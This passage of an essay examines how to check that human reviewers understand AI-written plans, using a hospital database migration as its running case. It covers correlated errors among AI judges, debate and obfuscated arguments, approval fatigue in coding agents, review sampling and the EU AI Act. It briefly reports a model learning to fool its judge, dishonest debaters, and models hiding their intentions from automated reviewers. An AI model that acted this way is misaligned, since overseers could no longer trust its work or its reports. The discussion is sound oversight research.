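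*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a different kind of model as a judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of AI judge made many of the same errors.

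Adding AI examiners helps less than it seems to. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors had a correlation of about 0.7 within panels of AI judges from one model family and about 0.95 within panels from another. By the formula for related questions, seven judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 7/(1 + 6 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3 independent ones. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

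AI judges seem particularly bad at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found this with AI-written clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made the judges good at detecting omissions. It also cites a study in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages, and about the same share of the errors. Neither an AI examiner nor a doctor can therefore be relied on to notice that the drug cabinets are missing.

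Checking each step of a solution isn't enough either, because every step can be correct while the solution avoids the analysis the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked at AI solutions to hard science problems that reached the right answer by this kind of shortcut. AI judges missed more of the shortcuts when the problem was beyond their own ability, which is the hospital's situation if the planner is the more capable system.

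The hospital should therefore use an examiner from a different developer, but giving it different information would probably help more. An AI examiner with a list of every device connected to the old database could find the cabinets even if it reasons exactly like the planner. The examiner should also write its first questions before it sees the planner's explanation. If it makes a mistake, it may repeat it every time, like the Bar-Ilan system that made the same deduction 148 times.

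### Questioning the planner

The reviewer could instead question the AI system that wrote the plan. This tests the plan more than it tests the reviewer, but the planner is likely to know the most about the answers. However, the planner may be wrong, or may have learned to say whatever gets plans approved, and the reviewer can't easily tell.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of questioning with people in all the roles. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story they couldn't read. In one version, the judge questioned a single expert who had read the story and who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the right answer 74% of the time. In the other version, two experts argued for opposite answers, and judges were right 84% of the time. In 52% of the errors made with a single expert, the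 judge was wrong because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence.

The questions themselves may have contributed little. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used AI systems as the experts, judges who could ask questions during a debate were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a transcript. With a single expert, the judges' most common mistake was failing to get it to reveal the key passages. This suggests that follow-up questions from people who don't know the subject may not help much.

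An opponent supplies the knowledge that the questioner lacks. In 2018, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer while a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The first system writes a complicated change to some software, and the second claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes how one step uses a library (a collection of ready-made code), and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

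Debaters can also cross-examine each other. Under the rules Barnes and Christiano describe, a copy of the AI debater is saved each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy was saved before the debate moved on, so it can't adjust its answer to suit later arguments. This works like the separate interviews about the restaurant lunch, except that both accounts come from the same system. If the planner claims that the log keeps "every change", the opponent can ask a saved copy whether that includes the first 10,000 on a busy night.

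### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can defend a false conclusion with an argument so long that neither side knows which step is wrong. The honest debater knows there must be a mistake but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove is not prime, though nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number X, then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to say which. A judge could probably spot the trick in this example. But Barnes and Christiano constructed similar arguments for every physics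 question they were studying, and they couldn't tell those arguments apart from honest ones.

At the hospital, the planner might support its claim that the move is safe with 1,000 smaller claims, each about one type of record. A second AI system has seen many such moves go wrong and doubts that this one is safe, but doesn't know which claim is false. If exactly one claim is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees 50 true claims, as they would if the plan were safe.

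Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by no longer requiring the critic to find the mistake. In their version, the prover breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If the estimator gives each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 37%. A prover that doesn't know where its own mistake is will struggle to show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

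An honest planner with a good plan can lose in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. Otherwise the method rejects the argument even if it is right. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which they have since corrected. Rejecting a good plan is a reasonable way to fail when patients' records are at stake, and it gives the planner a reason to write sturdier plans. A plan that needs 1,000 things to go right is fragile, but a tested way to return to the old database makes it less so if someone notices the problem in time.

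Their guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since provided rules that work for each individual question. Suppose Alice argues that most papers on a topic support her method because two-thirds of them do. If no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so her opponent Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of those at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob can object that an argument is this sensitive to a single error, and Alice then loses.

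Li and colleagues also prove that no debate rules can do substantially better on such problems if they treat human judgment as a black box, as all earlier theories of debate did. In those theories, the judge also answers the smallest questions correctly, but real judges make mistakes.

### Debates with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, in which debate helped a little. The experiment collected 507 judgments about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Debate clearly worked better, but 58% is only slightly above the 50% expected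 from random guessing.

Style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. When one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression, verdicts shifted toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study included only debates in which these tactics had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

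An opponent can help AI judges too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique.

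Debate may be more useful in training than in one-off decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding whether its solutions were right. The model gradually learned to fool the judge, so its marks rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But the critic had to keep to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every time by writing at length.

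The hospital could therefore ask a second AI system for one short critique of the plan and have the reviewer check that critique. If the objection is that the log will overwrite its oldest entries on a busy night, the reviewer can check page 31 or fill the log on a test copy.

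## Checking reviewers who approve AI plans every day

Unlike a doctoral candidate, who has years to study one thesis, the hospital's reviewer might have to approve thirty plans in a day. Most would be much shorter than the database plan, but each would be new, and by the twenty-fifth the reviewer would be tired and a ward would be waiting for the change. This volume makes premise 6, that the check is easy enough to repeat as often as needed, harder to satisfy. It also makes the questions easier to predict, which undermines premise 2.

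If an examiner checks three plans a day and asks three questions about each, the reviewer hears 45 questions in a five-day week, enough to learn the examiner's habits. If the examiner nearly always asks what happens when a step runs late, a reviewer who notices this will soon look for that in every plan and skim the rest.

A reviewer can ask the AI system that wrote the plan which questions are likely to come up and how to answer them. If the examiner is a similar model, many of the planner's guesses will probably be right. The hospital can measure this by having the planner list twenty questions it predicts and counting how many the examiner asks. If many match, the examiner should discard the questions on the list and ask others.

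### How often people approve, and how closely they look

Programmers already work in somewhat similar conditions. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, may ask permission to run a command or present a whole plan for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Users can get hundreds of permission requests a day, and Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

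The 97% approval rate doesn't show this by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system that reviews such requests at OpenAI approves about 99% of them.

An Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the later group may also have contained more careless people to begin with, because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth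 request sooner.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People seem to do better when they know they are looking for threats. In a browser game about approving commands under time pressure, players missed one threat in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

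Permission requests often give people very little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these requests show a command but not its effects, so someone who approves a short command to run a setup script has approved whatever the script contains. Questioning that person about the request would mostly show that they hadn't seen the script.

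A pull request is more like the hospital's plan. It is a proposed change to a program, which someone normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise.

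Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the quality of the code, which may have improved. Comments are also a crude measure of attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that the median human comment was only 11 words long.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, describe an opposite trend. The share of merged AI-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. Both findings could be right, since more changes may get a human review while each reviewer approves more readily. The periods they cover also barely overlap. A review may not be independent, because in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work.

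The time people spend reviewing is harder to measure. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which covers 230 AI-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026, gives a median time from opening to merging of 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex and 25 minutes for Claude Code. These times include waiting, and 44.3% of the pull requests had no human reviewer, so the medians are a poor measure of reading time.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners had up to ten minutes to review each of four files, which averaged 77 lines. The practitioners looked up to 60% longer at code labeled as AI-written, though people had written all the files. So people don't automatically read code carelessly when told that AI wrote it, at least during an hour in a laboratory.

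Conditions were different at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), an account from inside the company, reports that one engineer approved eight pull requests within ten minutes. Together they changed 1,325 lines, which would have taken almost three hours to read at 77 lines per ten minutes. The engineer may have read some of the code earlier, and probably had help. One of the two engineers Manji surveyed said that AI agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, while the engineer checks the findings and makes the decision.

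Sometimes it is unclear whether a person decided anything. Over two weeks, the startup made 263 merges into the main version, and for 71 of them the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. Even a poor examiner would have found out whether Manji had read a given change.

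### Less practice, less understanding

Reviewers may also understand less because AI systems do the work they once learned from. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized experiment with software developers. According to Anthropic's summary, the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, knew Python but not Trio, a library for Python programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request, and the other could not. Everyone then took a quiz they knew was coming, without AI.

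The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is most of what a reviewer does. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then asked follow-up questions averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious participants might have scored well anyway. It is still worth testing whether reviewers understand a plan better when they have to question the planner before the examiner questions them.

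The quiz was a fixed written test given a few minutes after the task, so it can't show how much people understood a month later or how they would have handled follow-ups. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar gap in memory. Right after a session, 48% of students who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of those who had worked without it. A reviewer who can't remember anything in a plan is unlikely to spot a conflict with the next one, though they don't need to remember it word for word.

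The reviewers in both studies at least had a small program to review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Someone who approves a change to such a program can understand the change but only some of what it will affect.

### Thirty approvals a day

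The numbers here are illustrative unless a source is named. A reviewer who approves thirty plans in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, which is also the time limit of the AI-run examinations at Bar-Ilan. If the hospital checked every approval, the reviewer would spend the whole day answering questions about plans and have no time to read them. An AI examiner costs about a dollar per sitting, so the reviewer's time would limit the number of checks far more than money would.

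Reviewers at Bashi AI gave a median of 6.5 approvals a day. At 16 minutes of questions per approval, checking all of them would take an hour and 44 minutes a day, which is a lot but possible. Checking every change would be impractical at Anthropic, which merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At the same 16 minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 8,000 hours a day, the full working time of 1,000 people.

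Checking a random tenth of the hospital's thirty approvals takes 48 minutes and leaves the reviewer about 14 minutes to read each plan. Suppose a check catches two-thirds of approvals made without understanding, which is about the rate at which the trained airport agents caught liars. Nobody knows whether that rate applies to understanding. Each such approval then has a 1 in 15 chance of being caught (1/10 × 2/3). If a reviewer makes 20 of them, the chance that none is caught is (14/15)²⁰, or about one in four.

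False alarms are another problem. Suppose reviewers don't understand 5% of the plans they approve, and the check wrongly flags 5% of the ones they do understand.

| Of 1,000 checked approvals | Number | Flagged once | Flagged again by a second examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer doesn't understand | 50 | 33 | 22 |
| Reviewer understands | 950 | 48 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 41% | 90% |

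With one examiner, most of the flagged reviewers understood the plan. A hospital that reprimanded everyone it flagged would punish more good approvals than bad ones, and its reviewers would soon hate the check. It would be better to follow each flag with a second conversation with a different examiner. But 28 of the 50 bad approvals would then go through. The 90% figure also depends on the two examiners making unrelated mistakes, and a reviewer who gets flustered with one will often get flustered with the other.

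### Why sampling works better on habits than on single mistakes

Suppose a reviewer has stopped reading plans and faces three random checks a day. If each check has a two-thirds chance of catching them, they have a 1 in 27 chance of getting through a day uncaught. One check may be unreliable, but combining several gives a more reliable result. By the estimate from the Bar-Ilan scores, a reliable result takes about nine sittings, or three days of checks. It would measure how well the reviewer usually understands plans, so it couldn't establish how well they understood a particular one.

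Sampling can also discourage carelessness. Suppose reading a plan properly takes ten minutes longer than skimming it. If a hospital randomly checks one plan in ten, skimming leads to a flag 6.7% of the time and proper reading 0.5%. Reading properly therefore saves the reviewer time only if a flag takes up more than about 160 minutes of their time (10 ÷ 0.062), perhaps as an afternoon of retraining. Most people don't do this calculation, and many read carefully because they care about patients. But a hospital that samples one plan in ten and does nothing about the results shouldn't expect much deterrence.

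Nor should it expect to deter people who sincerely think they understand.

The database move may be the one approval in a year that could destroy patient records. With random sampling, there is a 90% chance that nobody questions the reviewer about it, and a 93% chance that a failure to understand it goes unnoticed. Catching the same reviewer on Tuesday over a plan for the printers would not recover records lost on Saturday. Questioning reviewers after they approve plans still helps change their habits, but when a plan is irreversible, the reviewer has to be questioned before anyone carries it out.

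Even then, one check would miss a third of the failures, and two checks with unrelated errors would together miss a ninth. So the hospital also needs protection that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as a tested way to return to the old database.

### Other ways to use the reviewer's time

The table compares five designs for a reviewer with thirty approvals a day, again with 16-minute checks.

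| Design | Time spent on questions | Catches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 8 hours a day | Any failure to understand | Leaves no time to read the plans |
| Check a random tenth | 48 minutes a day | Habitual carelessness | Misses most single failures |
| Check the two riskiest plans | 32 minutes a day | Failures that would do the most harm | Somebody has to recognize the risk |
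| Certify reviewers with nine checks a year | 2 hours 24 minutes a year | Lack of basic knowledge | Can't show that anyone read today's plan |
| Combine thirty plans into three and check each | 48 minutes a day | Conflicts between plans | Each check covers less of the plan |

Some companies already give riskier changes more human review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software developer Simon Willison reports that the Claude Code team reviews critical changes manually but increasingly relies on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. Neither practice tests whether the reviewer understood the change.

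The hospital should use a fixed rule to identify risky plans, which is safer than letting the planner decide. For example, it could check every plan that touches patient records or that staff couldn't reverse within an hour. A rule can still miss a risky plan that looks minor, or an irreversible change that the planner has split into ten small ones. Sampling a tenth of the other plans would reveal some of these misses. Checking that sample and the two riskiest plans would take about 77 minutes a day.

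An AI system could also screen requests first. In Trębacz and colleagues' example from OpenAI, an agent took 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have interrupted the user for approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven, and only three of the seven ended with a question to the user. A person would have time for a proper conversation about three decisions. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make requests that look harmless, and those would never reach the person.

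Certification is the cheapest design and the most familiar, since hospitals already rely on it for doctors. It could exclude a reviewer who doesn't know what a change log is. But in medical examinations, performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next, and a certificate earned in March is even weaker evidence of whether a tired reviewer read a plan in November.

The case for fewer, larger approvals rests partly on Anthropic's report that users rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also describes approving a whole plan, instead of each step, as a way to reduce fatigue. However, users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have studied it closely. A larger plan also has more parts that could interfere with one another, but they could interfere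 just as badly if the reviewer approved them separately, and then nobody would be looking at them together.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. A long run isn't very suspicious if most proposals are good, because a careful reviewer who rightly approves 97% of them has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row. Rotation may prevent habits from forming, but each new reviewer knows less about the systems. Rotating the examiners instead seems more useful, because it makes the questions less predictable and keeps an experienced reviewer in place.

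### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, official consolidated text) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

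The article doesn't mention any test, live or written, of whether they understand. It is also mainly about understanding the system, whereas the hospital's examiner asks about a particular plan. A reviewer could know the planner's strengths and weaknesses and still not have read page 31. The strictest rule about individual decisions applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but neither has to explain the decision to an examiner.

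Companies that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Periodic certification would fit that duty better than a daily check. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the Act for making the system's provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, even though the bias arises where people use the system. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the hospital using the system can keep a reviewer's workload below thirty plans a day.

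*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. Questioning reviewers about real plans could provide some of the missing evidence, as long as the regulator had reason to believe the reviewers didn't expect the questions.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A system that plans database moves may not count as high-risk even then.

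Companies can introduce a check without waiting for a law. Manji's checklist for teams that use coding agents includes periodically asking reviewers what they read and what they rely on. Bashi AI had not yet tried this. These questions would take much less time than an oral examination and would identify reviewers who admit to skimming, but a reviewer who read every line and still misunderstood the plan would pass.
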